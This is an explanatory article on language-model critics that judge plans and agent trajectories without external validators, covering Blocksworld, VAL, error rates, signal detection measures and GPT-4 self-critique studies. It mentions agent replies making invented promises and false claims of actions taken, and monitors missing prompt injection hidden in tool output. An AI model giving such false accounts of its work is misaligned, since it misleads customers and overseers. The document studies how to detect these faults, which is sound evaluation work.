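# Language-model critics of plans and agent trajectories without external checkers

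## What judging a plan without a checker involves

A language-model critic is a language model asked to judge a plan or an agent's trajectory and explain any problems it finds. A plan is a sequence of actions proposed before any of them are taken. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or querying a database, and reads the results. A trajectory is the record of one run, including the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and their results. Developers use critics to stop bad plans before they do damage, to score finished runs, and to point out problems for another model to correct.

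A program can check whether a plan works for only a few kinds of task. For the rest, the critic must rely on its own reading. Language models often get these judgements wrong, though not on every test. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, measured 99.59% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a simplified plan-checking benchmark. One possible remedy is to tell the critic to be skeptical. This might help it tell flawed work from sound work, or it might only make it reject more. Testing this requires tasks where the correct verdict is known, such as classical planning problems.

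### States, actions and valid plans

Classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the planner acts, every action has a predictable outcome, the planner can see everything, and change comes in discrete steps (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026, *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*).

A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold for it to be possible, and effects, the facts it changes. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a widely used set of planning tests for language models, splits the effects into facts the action makes true (add effects) and facts it makes false (delete effects). An action a is possible in the current state s when pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the new state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end.

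*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the two definitions that matter for a critic. A plan is executable if each action is possible in the state produced by the actions before it. It is valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. So a plan can fail because a step is impossible, or because all its steps are possible but don't achieve the goal.

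The standard toy example is Blocksworld: some blocks, a table, and one hand that can hold one block. A block is clear if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) prints the four actions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the usual formal language for such problems. In words they come to this:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
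|---|---|---|---|
| pick up X | X is clear, X is on the table, hand is empty | holding X | X is clear, X is on the table, hand is empty |
| put down X | holding X | X is clear, X is on the table, hand is empty | holding X |
| stack X on Y | holding X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X, Y is clear |
| unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty |

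### A sound plan and a flawed one

Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, and they like it because the two halves of the goal get in each other's way. Here is a plan that works, with the state after each step:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | C on A; A and B on the table; hand empty; clear: B, C |
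| 1 | unstack C from A | A and B on the table; holding C; clear: A, B |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C on the table; hand empty; clear: A, B, C |
| 3 | pick up B | A and C on the table; holding B; clear: A, C |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table; hand empty; clear: A, B |
| 5 | pick up A | B on C; C on the table; holding A; clear: B |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table; hand empty; clear: A |

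The flawed plan uses the same six actions. It opens in the same way, then builds the top of the tower before the bottom:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | A and B on the table; holding C; clear: A, B |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C on the table; hand empty; clear: A, B, C |
| 3 | pick up A | B and C on the table; holding A; clear: B, C |
| 4 | stack A on B | A on B; B and C on the table; hand empty; clear: A, C |
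| 5 | pick up B | impossible: B is not clear, because A is on it |
| 6 | stack B on C | never reached |

This flaw is easy to miss. Two of the three preconditions of step 5 hold, since B is on the table and the hand is empty. A careless reader who applies the effects of steps 5 and 6 anyway will reach the goal, with A on B and B on C. The resulting state will also include B as clear even though A is on it, but only a reader who checks for that will notice. So besides checking whether the plan reaches the goal, the critic has to check whether each step's preconditions still hold, and here step 4 removed a fact that step 5 needs.

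The other way a plan can fail is that every action is possible but the goal is not reached. If the sound plan stops after step 4, for example, A is still on the table. A critic's verdict can distinguish between the two failures. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, a Google DeepMind paper by Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), the critic ends with one of three phrases: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached.

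### What VAL does

A plan validator computes the tables above. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the best-known validator, built to check several thousand competitors' plans for the third International Planning Competition. Given a domain description, a problem and a plan, VAL simulates the plan one action at a time, checks each action's preconditions against the current state, and checks the goal at the end. It is still the standard tool for PDDL plans, according to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026).

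VAL's simplest mode reports only that a plan failed. A more verbose mode names the failed actions, and another component works out which facts would have to change. For the flawed plan above, the rules of Howey and colleagues produce only the advice that B must be clear at step 5. VAL does not specify which action should achieve this.

A program such as VAL is a sound validator, meaning that it accepts a plan only if the plan is valid under the PDDL description it is given. If the real block B is glued to the table and the PDDL file leaves this out, VAL will accept an otherwise valid plan that moves B, even though no robot can carry it out.

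Plan checking is a simple procedure. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) describes it as following the actions in order and seeing whether the preconditions and the goal hold. This makes Blocksworld a convenient place to study critics. Researchers ask the critic for a verdict without giving it access to the plan validator VAL, then use VAL to grade the verdict.

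### Why most tasks have no VAL

Outside such test beds, there is usually no validator. Bohnet and colleagues say that for most planning tasks of interest, it is unrealistic to assume a perfect evaluator will be available when the system is in use.

One difficulty is that somebody has to write the formal model. Balyo and colleagues, who use planning to test video games, still rely on human experts for this. The effort is worthwhile for them because one model of a game serves hundreds of tests, but it would not be for a single holiday itinerary or a one-off database migration.

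A language model can try to write the formal description, but someone then has to check whether the description is right. Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 translate plans into a formal model and a goal formula, which a conventional model-checking program then tested. About 7% of cases produced no usable result. Accuracy on the rest was 95.89%, lower than when GPT-5 judged the plans directly. Some of the formal models that passed the check also failed to capture fully the intent of the original plan. *VerifierBench* (2026) covers a related shortcut, in which language models write executable checkers for agent tasks. In one batch, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checkers rejected every test case, including the sound ones. A model-written checker is still an external program, but it should be tested before anyone treats it as a sound validator.

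Hidden state also makes judging harder. In classical planning the planner sees everything, whereas an agent working on a computer sees a screen or the output of a command. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that the decisive evidence may lie in a file, an application setting or a background process that no screenshot shows, and that even human evaluators then struggle to judge the run. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues add that realistic benchmarks for web or software agents leave the rules of the environment implicit. A script may confirm that the run ended well but not that each action along the way was permissible.

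Goals also cause trouble because people state them in prose. "Make the report clearer", for example, has no PDDL form. Howey and colleagues had already mentioned goals that are political, ambiguous, secretive or changeable, and that "cannot be expressed in any planning language". Balyo and colleagues assembled 90 goals, more than half of them from colleagues with no experience of PDDL. They chose the goals so that 45 could not be expressed in the given domain, so the even split doesn't show how common such goals are. Some goals needed facts that the model of the game did not contain, or objects that did not exist in it. Others were too vague to define precisely. With an early version of the prompt, language models often wrote a formal goal anyway, and a validator would then have checked plans against a goal the user had not set.

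### What the critic can see

An external checker is any source of truth outside the critic's own reading, such as a validator, a simulator, a test suite, or a query of the real environment. Whether a critic has one depends on what information it receives, and three arrangements are common.

**When the critic sees only a plan**, no action has happened yet, so there is no feedback to read. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave their critic a description of Blocksworld, a problem and a proposed plan, and asked for a verdict. That text contains everything the critic needs to fill in the tables above by itself, so any mistake is a mistake of reasoning. To judge a plan for moving a company's email to a new provider, the critic also has to supply the rules of the domain from its own knowledge, which may be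 wrong.

A recorded trajectory includes tool outputs, which give the critic some evidence from the world, but only what the agent happened to collect. If the agent never opened the file it claimed to have saved, the critic can't open it either. The critic can also misjudge what the log shows. *AgentForesight* (2026), which trains a model to raise an alarm while a team of agents is still working, describes a run on an algebra problem in which one agent's check wrongly reported an error. The agent corrected itself a step later and the run ended with the right answer, but the monitor had raised an alarm over the temporary mistake. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns safety monitoring of long trajectories, found that monitors failed to flag unsafe trajectories mostly when no single step looked harmful and the danger lay in how the steps connected, for instance when an instruction hidden in a tool's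 output took over the agent.

A judge with access to a live environment can check the results of an agent's run directly. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the final state of databases, file systems and office documents after each run and let the judge inspect them with tools. For search tasks, the judge could run its own searches. Across 155 tasks and 516 trajectories, this raised the average F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure that accounts for both missed and wrongly claimed successes, by 0.13 over judges that only read the trajectories, but the average was still only about 0.72. Access to the environment helps a good deal, but the judge must know what to query and how to interpret the answer.

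A critic judges without an external checker if it uses only the plan or the recorded trajectory, and not the live environment. The verifier that Cui and colleagues built fits this description until it starts probing the system. It first examines the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's operations, goes back to earlier screenshots if those leave doubt, and only then runs commands or operates the computer.

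Some trajectories already include an external checker's result. If a trajectory ends with the output of a complete test suite, and those tests decide whether the task is done, the critic only has to repeat the result. We can learn little from a high score on such trajectories about how the critic would do without the test results. More often the trajectory contains weaker evidence, such as two passing tests that the agent wrote itself, and the critic still has to judge what they prove.

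### Two kinds of error

A critic that answers yes or no can make two kinds of error. It can approve a flawed item, such as the plan that tries to pick up B from under A. This is a false acceptance, and it lets a bad action go ahead. The critic can also reject a sound item, such as the plan that builds the tower from the bottom. This is a false rejection, and it discards good work that the planner may replace with something worse.

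The two error rates do not always change together, and a single accuracy figure does not show which one changed. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six language models judged whether programs were correct. Going from the most direct prompt to the fullest one raised the share of correct programs they rejected from 10.6% to 16.0%, while the share of faulty programs they accepted barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%.

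That study uses the plain terms. Many others write "false positive" and "false negative", and they disagree about which verdict is the positive one. Planning papers tend to treat "this plan is valid" as the positive result, while papers on monitoring agents tend to treat the alarm as positive. The same phrase then names opposite mistakes:

| Work | What counts as a false positive or false alarm | Plain name |
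|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) | the critic calls an invalid plan valid | false acceptance |
| Stechly and colleagues | the critic accepts an invalid solution | false acceptance |
| *TRACE* | the monitor flags a harmless trajectory as risky | false rejection |
| *AgentForesight* | the monitor raises an alarm on a safe run | false rejection |
| Balyo and colleagues | the model writes a formal goal for a request that has none | neither; it concerns translation |

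The denominator usually shows whether an error rate measures false acceptance or false rejection. Stechly and colleagues divide their Blocksworld false positives by 345 invalid plans, which gives a false acceptance rate. *AgentForesight* reports 4 false alarms among 169 safe runs, which gives a false rejection rate.

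## Measuring whether a critic finds flaws or only rejects more

A critic that rejects everything catches every flaw, so a high catch rate (the share of flawed items rejected) is not a reason to trust a critic unless we also know how often it rejects sound items. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve language models whether Verilog hardware designs, which the models could not simulate, met their specifications. The test had 114 specifications, each with one correct and one faulty design. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 98.2% of the faulty designs and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96.5%, but GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, while Haiku rejected 1.8%.

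A critic's discrimination is its catch rate minus its false rejection rate. A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic that rejects flawed and sound items equally often scores 0, whether it rejects all, half or none of them. Here GPT-4.1 scores 0.39 and Haiku scores 0.95.

Statisticians call this difference Youden's J and have long used it for medical tests. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing between judges because it does not depend on the share of test items that are flawed. Accuracy, precision (the share of rejections that are correct) and F1 all do. In one of the paper's cases, 8.3% of 1,000 items were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other items, while judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B scored higher on accuracy and F1, mostly because harmless items were so common, but A had the higher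 Youden's J, 0.61 to 0.49.

Collot and colleagues want a judge for comparing how often different models misbehave, and A is better for that purpose. If one agent fails 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a discrimination of 0.61 will on average show a gap of 6.1 points. Someone who uses the critic to block actions might still choose B if false rejections do a lot of harm. It is best to report both rates along with the difference.

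### Sensitivity and criterion

The discrimination measure can change even when a critic has only become more willing to reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates this willingness from the ability to tell flawed items from sound ones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the method.

Suppose that each item gives the critic some amount of evidence of a flaw, which we can treat as a single number. Flawed items have higher numbers on average, but the two groups overlap. The critic rejects an item when its number is above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The formulas are:

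d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked case, the two rates are 0.9332 and 0.3085, whose z values are 1.5 and −0.5. That gives d′ = 2 and c = −0.5. Rejection is the positive response here, so a negative c means the critic leans toward rejecting.

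If d′ stays at 2 and only the threshold moves, the rates change like this:

| Criterion c | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 0.62 |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 0.62 |
| −1 | 98% | 50% | 0.48 |

An instruction that only makes a critic reject more will move it down this table. Its catch rate rises, which looks like progress, but its false rejection rate soon rises faster. An instruction that helps the critic detect flaws would raise d′ instead. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a close parallel from jury research, where different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

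The same thing can happen with language models. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. In one comparison, they added a detailed account of the checks the recommending assistant had supposedly made. The catch rate stayed at 99% or above, but false rejections rose from 39% to 60%, and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The models had mainly become readier to reject, since c moved from −0.94 to −1.59 while d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66. Accuracy alone would suggest that they had become worse at the task.

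The small rise in d′ does not show an improvement, because d′ is unreliable when a critic catches nearly every flaw. A rate of exactly 1 has an infinite z, so the usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of items in each group. Catching 20 flaws out of 20 then gives a z of 1.98, and catching 200 out of 200 gives 2.81. Two critics with perfect catch rates and the same false rejection rate can therefore differ by about 0.8 in d′ just because one was tested on more flaws. Comparing critics on the same items helps, as does including some flaws that are hard enough for critics to miss.

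The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence is normally distributed in both groups, with the same spread. Yes-or-no verdicts aren't enough to test this assumption. If it is false, d′ will change somewhat when the threshold changes.

A third measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, needs no threshold. The critic gives each item a graded score, and the tester plots the catch rate against the false rejection rate for every cut-off. The area under the curve is the chance that the critic scores a randomly chosen flawed item as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Many critics return only a verdict, but the tester can still calculate discrimination for them.

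### Testing with clean twins

None of these measures helps much if the flawed test items differ from the sound ones in other ways. If the flawed plans are longer, for example, a critic that tends to reject long plans will seem to discriminate. To avoid this, the tester copies an item known to be sound and inserts a single flaw into the copy. The critic judges each version separately, with the same prompt. Discrimination is then the number of pairs in which the critic rejects only the flawed version, minus the number in which it rejects only the original, divided by the total number of pairs.

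The six-step Blocksworld plan that solves the Sussman anomaly would make a good correct plan to pair with a flawed copy. Deleting its second step, "put down C", makes the next step impossible, because the hand still holds C when it should pick up B. The plan validator VAL can confirm that the original plan is valid and the edited one is not. A critic that rejects both plans gets no credit for catching the flaw.

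Without a validator, the labels need more careful checking. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) inserted errors into the trajectories of agents that work with medical records. The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 trajectories from which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check. Passing the grader did not show that a run was sound, so the unedited version of each trajectory also had to pass a stricter program that checked each step.

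Some supposed flaws also turn out not to be real. Mahmud found that in six of the initial 120 pairs of hardware designs, the "faulty" design worked the same as the correct one and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the models had seemed to miss.

There is no good substitute for reading some of the items. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in which a length limit had silently truncated one model's texts. The truncation created a false effect that persisted in larger samples and in a replication. The fault was discovered only when someone read the raw texts.

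As another control, Ghafouri added 60 trajectories with harmless edits, such as a different order of fields or an extra zero at the end of a decimal. If a critic rejects these more often than the originals, it is reacting to signs of editing.

It also helps to check whether the critic names the right flaw. In Mahmud's test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them. A developer who passes such objections to another model for repair would often be asking it to fix a defect that isn't there.

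### The trajectory-judge study

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used clean twins to test judges of agent trajectories on a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent handles refund requests with seven tools. Under a written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and tell the customer only what the record supports. The refund tool does not enforce this procedure, so an agent can skip the eligibility check and still issue the correct refund.

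A fixed script produced the correct runs. Mohammadi then made one edit at a time and replayed the edited run, so every tool output still came from the simulation. The 400 test trajectories consisted of 100 correct runs and 50 examples of each of six faults. The test set also included the correct original for 251 of the 300 faulty runs, and the discrimination figures come from these pairs.

Five judges gave verdicts. The first was an ordinary program with eight rules. The second was Qwen2.5 14B, which saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The third was the same model, given the full trajectory and told to check each step against the procedure. The fourth was Llama 3.1 8B, with the same input and instruction as the third. The fifth was a majority vote over three samples from the third judge.

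The two single-pass 14B judges did very differently on the six faults. Discrimination is in brackets:

| Inserted fault | Reply changes? | 14B, reply only | 14B, checks each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | no | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | no | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
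| Refunds an unauthorised amount | no | 76% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run and its clean twin and could not have detected the fault. Its catch rates for these faults still ranged from 34% to 76%, because it often rejected the clean replies as well. For example, it rejected 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. The two faults with the highest catch rates were the ones that could occur only where a refund was due.

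When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the catch rates on these four faults fell to between 20% and 26%. Discrimination was zero in both tests. Someone looking only at the catch rates would have wrongly concluded that the judge had become much worse at finding these faults, when it never saw them in either test.

The 8B judge rejected 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones. Its F1 score was still 0.85, because three quarters of the test set was faulty and F1 does not count clean runs that are correctly accepted. Its explanations were better than its verdicts, naming the step that Mohammadi had altered in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it rejected. Its stated confidence was less useful because it was 0.90 for 89% of the runs, which is too little variation for an ROC curve.

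The step-checking 14B judge rejected none of the 100 clean runs and caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, but it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. These promises used four different sentences. The judge caught all 8 uses of the one that offered the customer a voucher as an apology, but only 1 of the 42 uses of the other three. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the record. The judge found all six steps correct and approved the run with a confidence of 0.92. The procedure in its prompt said that the reply must assert only what the observations support, but including that rule was not enough to make the model apply it.

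Majority voting tripled the cost and did not help. In most cases where the critic missed a promise, all three samples had missed it. The rule-based program caught every example of four kinds of fault and rejected no clean run, but it missed all 100 faults involving the repeated order lookup or the text of the reply because it had no rules for them.

The reply-only and step-checking judges had different instructions as well as different information, so Mohammadi ran another experiment to separate the two. The 14B model saw every step, but the prompt told it to object only if the reply gave it a reason to. Its discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when the prompt told it to check each step. The model rejected none of 141 clean runs under either prompt, so the step-checking prompt raised the catch rate with no visible increase in false rejections.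 A skeptical prompt would have to do the same to count as an improvement. However, the step-checking prompt gave the model a procedure rather than just telling it to be doubtful. It also removed a restriction, since the other prompt had more or less told the model to ignore faults in the steps.

Ghafouri's clinical test supports this reading. Six open-weight models judged full trajectories under three instructions: assess overall whether the task was done correctly and safely, examine each step, or work through a safety checklist. Their discrimination on errors that left the final answer unchanged was 0.80, 0.81 and 0.83, respectively, so more detailed instructions added little once the basic question was broad enough. Seeing the full trajectory mattered far more. When the judges saw only the final answer, their discrimination on the same errors was −0.01, and they rejected 56% of the clean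 runs.

### What a rejection means when faults are rare

Three quarters of Mohammadi's trajectories were faulty. In ordinary use the share may be much smaller, and then even a low false rejection rate can produce many false alarms. If p is the share of runs that are faulty, precision is:

p × catch rate / [p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false rejection rate]

If 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, the step-checking 14B judge should catch about 43 of them, because it caught 85.7% of all faults in the test. It rejected none of the 100 clean runs in the test, and if it also rejects none of the 950 clean runs here, its precision is 1.00. But 100 clean runs are too few to establish a false-rejection rate of zero, and the 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. At that rate, the judge would reject about 34 clean runs along with the 43 faulty ones, and its precision would be only 0.55.

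The same calculation gives a precision of 0.09 for the reply-only judge. The 8B judge's precision is 0.05, the same as the share of runs that are faulty.

More clean runs narrow the interval. Showing that precision is at least 0.9 under these conditions would take about 730 clean runs with no false rejections. A test for a production system should include many clean runs, which are often easier to collect than convincing flaws.

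### Inserted faults and real ones

Inserted faults may be easier to catch than mistakes that models make themselves. Mahmud compared the two directly on 42 of the hardware designs, each of which had both a real bug, written by a code-generating model, and an inserted one. The twelve reviewer models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 inserted ones. False rejection rates were similar, at 22% and 21%, as expected because the correct designs were the same. Mahmud suggests that an inserted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a real one is in code that a model generated to look right.

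In Mohammadi's study, too, the judge caught a smaller share of real failures than of inserted ones. When Qwen2.5 14B acted as the support agent for 60 requests, the rule-based program and an outcome check found fault with 13 runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge rejected only 6 of these, though it had caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops in the same set of experiments. In seven of the real failures, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution, a pattern absent from the inserted faults. The judge also used the same model as the agent, which may have made these failures harder to detect.

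Some of the inserted faults carried an extra clue. In 75 of the runs that refunded the wrong amount, the reply still stated the authorised amount, so a judge that read the steps could detect the mismatch. The real agent always stated the amount it had refunded.

Any model that judges only the reply would show zero discrimination between flawed and clean cases when the reply is unchanged, because the two inputs are identical. The other figures come from one simulated support desk and two small models that run on a single workstation. The result for invented promises is based on only four sentences. A stronger model might well catch such promises, and a different task might expose other gaps, so a developer needs flawed cases and matching clean ones from the task the critic will judge.

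## Asking a model directly whether a plan is valid

The simplest critic is a language model that is given the rules of a domain, a problem and a plan, and asked whether the plan is valid. Two studies from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4, and later work on self-critique usually starts from them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and GPT-5's near-perfect score on the simplified benchmark of Ramani and colleagues suggests that newer models check plans much better, so the error rates below are out of date. The studies also show that the same critic can look very poor or fairly good depending on which of its verdicts are counted.

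### Self-critique on a hundred Blocksworld problems

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues used GPT-4 to write plans and to criticise them. The planner's prompt described Blocksworld in ordinary English, gave one example problem with its plan, and posed a new problem. The critic got no example of a checked plan and could put its objections in any form. The planner received any objections and tried again, until the critic approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed.

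The researchers ran this on 100 random problems and used the plan validator VAL to grade the last plan of each run. For comparison, they also ran the loop with VAL as the critic.

| Setup | Problems solved | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no critic | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 as critic | 55 of 100 | 3.48 |
| VAL as critic | 88 of 100 | 4.18 |

The planner solved 15 more problems with self-critique than with a single attempt, and 48 more when VAL checked its plans. Valmeekam and colleagues warn that even the gain from self-critique may come partly from the planner having more attempts.

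The critic's verdicts on the final plans explain much of the gap. It approved 54 of the 55 valid plans, but it also approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Its catch rate was 15.6% and its false rejection rate 1.8%, which gives a discrimination of 0.14. Of the 92 plans it approved, 54 (59%) were valid.

### The same question in four domains

In the second study, released in 2024 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Stechly and colleagues ran the same kind of loop on 100 problems in each of four domains. One was Blocksworld. Another was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A third was graph colouring, where the solver gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no line (or "edge") joins two points of the same colour.

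The fourth domain, Mystery Blocksworld, is Blocksworld with misleading names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the hand being empty becomes "harmony". The prompt states all the rules under the new names, so the renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Drew McDermott introduced such renaming to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on a particular domain.

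Stechly and colleagues also tested the critic outside the loop, on items whose correct verdicts they knew. For each version of Blocksworld they used 500 plans: 100 valid, 100 with an impossible step, 100 that could be carried out but did not reach the goal, 100 random and 100 written by GPT-4. They prepared 500 colourings in a similar way, and 4,100 expressions for the Game of 24.

The next table shows the measures used for critics above, calculated from the error counts in both studies. The last column is the criterion c, which is negative for a critic biased toward rejecting plans.

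| Test | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, final plans only (2023) | 15.6% (7 of 45) | 1.8% (1 of 55) | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| Blocksworld (2024) | 81.4% (281 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| Game of 24 | 89.6% (2,751 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) | 0.69 | −0.2 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 99.5% (395 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) | 0.02 | −2.2 |
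| Graph colouring | 93.5% (357 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) | −0.02 | −1.6 |

The Blocksworld figures for 2024 are a little uncertain. Stechly and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.8%, but their error counts give 82.4%. Their breakdown by type of plan also lists 49 wrongly approved plans instead of 64, which would make discrimination 0.70.

GPT-4 was too lenient in the 2023 loop, where it approved nearly every plan that reached the final count, and too strict in Mystery Blocksworld, where it rejected 97% of the valid plans. It caught almost all the invalid plans in Mystery Blocksworld, but its accuracy of 79.6% was barely above the 79.4% that a critic would have scored by rejecting all 500 plans. In graph colouring, rejecting everything would have scored 76.4%, better than GPT-4's 72.4%.

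Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld differ only in their names, so checking a plan means checking the same preconditions in the same order. Changing the names raised the false rejection rate from 15% to 97%. It also made planning less successful. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 was given the rules in English and no example, and it solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems but only 1 of 600 with the misleading names.

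Even the order of the answer made some difference. When the prompt asked for the faults before the verdict, GPT-4 wrongly approved 76 Blocksworld plans instead of 64, and wrongly rejected 13 instead of 24. It approved plans more readily, but its ability to discriminate between valid and invalid plans barely changed, rising from 0.66 to 0.70.

A critic that rejects almost everything can sharply reduce the number of problems solved when it is used in a loop. With self-critique, GPT-4 went from 16 solved problems to 2 in graph colouring, from 4 to none in Mystery Blocksworld, and from 5 to 3 in the Game of 24. Only Blocksworld improved, from 40 to 55, the same gain as in the 2023 work. The match is not independent confirmation, because Stechly and colleagues describe the 2023 work as preliminary results of the same project.

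A companion study, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), ran the loop on 100 colouring problems. In 40 runs, the planner produced a correct colouring at some point. The critic rejected 39 of these because of conflicts that did not exist, and the planner replaced them with worse ones. The other was kept only because the planner produced it after the last round of criticism. The critic approved four colourings in the experiment, all of them wrong.

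### How 84% and 18.6% can both be right

GPT-4's false acceptance rate in Blocksworld was 84% in the first study and 18.6% in the second. The rates differ mainly because the first study scored only the last plan of each run, and the loop stops as soon as the critic approves a plan.

For example, one of the runs that Stechly and colleagues print in full starts with a yellow block on a red one, an orange block on the yellow one, and a blue block on the table. The goal is a tower with orange at the bottom, then red, blue and yellow.

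The planner's first draft fails at its ninth step, which picks up the red block while the blue one is on it. The critic rejected the draft, but on the false ground that the blue block was on the yellow one. In the second draft, one step puts the orange block on the red block, which already has the blue block on it. The critic rejected this draft too, and its explanation was correct. The critic approved the third draft, which puts the orange block on the blue one instead. Every step in that draft is possible, but the finished tower is red, blue, orange, yellow from bottom to top, which meets only one of the three goal conditions.

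The critic gave the right verdict on two of the three drafts, but its accuracy is zero if only the final plan is scored. That score leaves out correct rejections, because each one leads to another draft, but it always includes a wrong approval, because approval ends the run.

In the 2023 study, a rejected plan was counted only if the run had used all its rounds. The critic rejected eight final plans, seven of them invalid, so those eight runs must have used all their rounds. The catch rate of 7 in 45 therefore mostly reflects how many runs reached the round limit.

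The published averages allow a rough correction. At 3.48 rounds per problem, the critic judged about 348 drafts, and it must have rejected the 248 that were not final. If all 248 were invalid, the critic wrongly approved 38 of 293 invalid drafts, or 13%. If a quarter of the 248 were valid, the rate would be 16%. Both rates are much closer to the second study's 18.6% than to 84%.

Even a modest false acceptance rate makes a loop of drafting and checking plans unreliable. If the rate is 18.6% and the verdicts are independent, a planner that writes 15 invalid drafts in a row would get at least one of them approved about 95% of the time.

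The false rejection rate of 1.8% is misleading for the same reason. When the critic rejects a valid draft, the planner replaces it, so the mistake usually isn't counted. GPT-4 rejected 22 of the 100 valid plans that Stechly and colleagues prepared themselves.

The second study's figure is also biased, because some of its invalid plans were very easy to catch. GPT-4 rejected all 100 random plans. It approved 17 (38%) of the 45 invalid plans it had written itself and rejected only 2 of its 55 valid ones, so its discrimination on its own plans was 0.59. This is probably the most useful number in either study for anyone who wants a model to check its own work.

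Bohnet and colleagues, who later got self-critique to improve plans, say the earlier critics missed nearly all the invalid plans (the true negatives). That is true of the final plans, but the critic had probably rejected most of the invalid drafts that came before them, a selection effect that is easy to overlook.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

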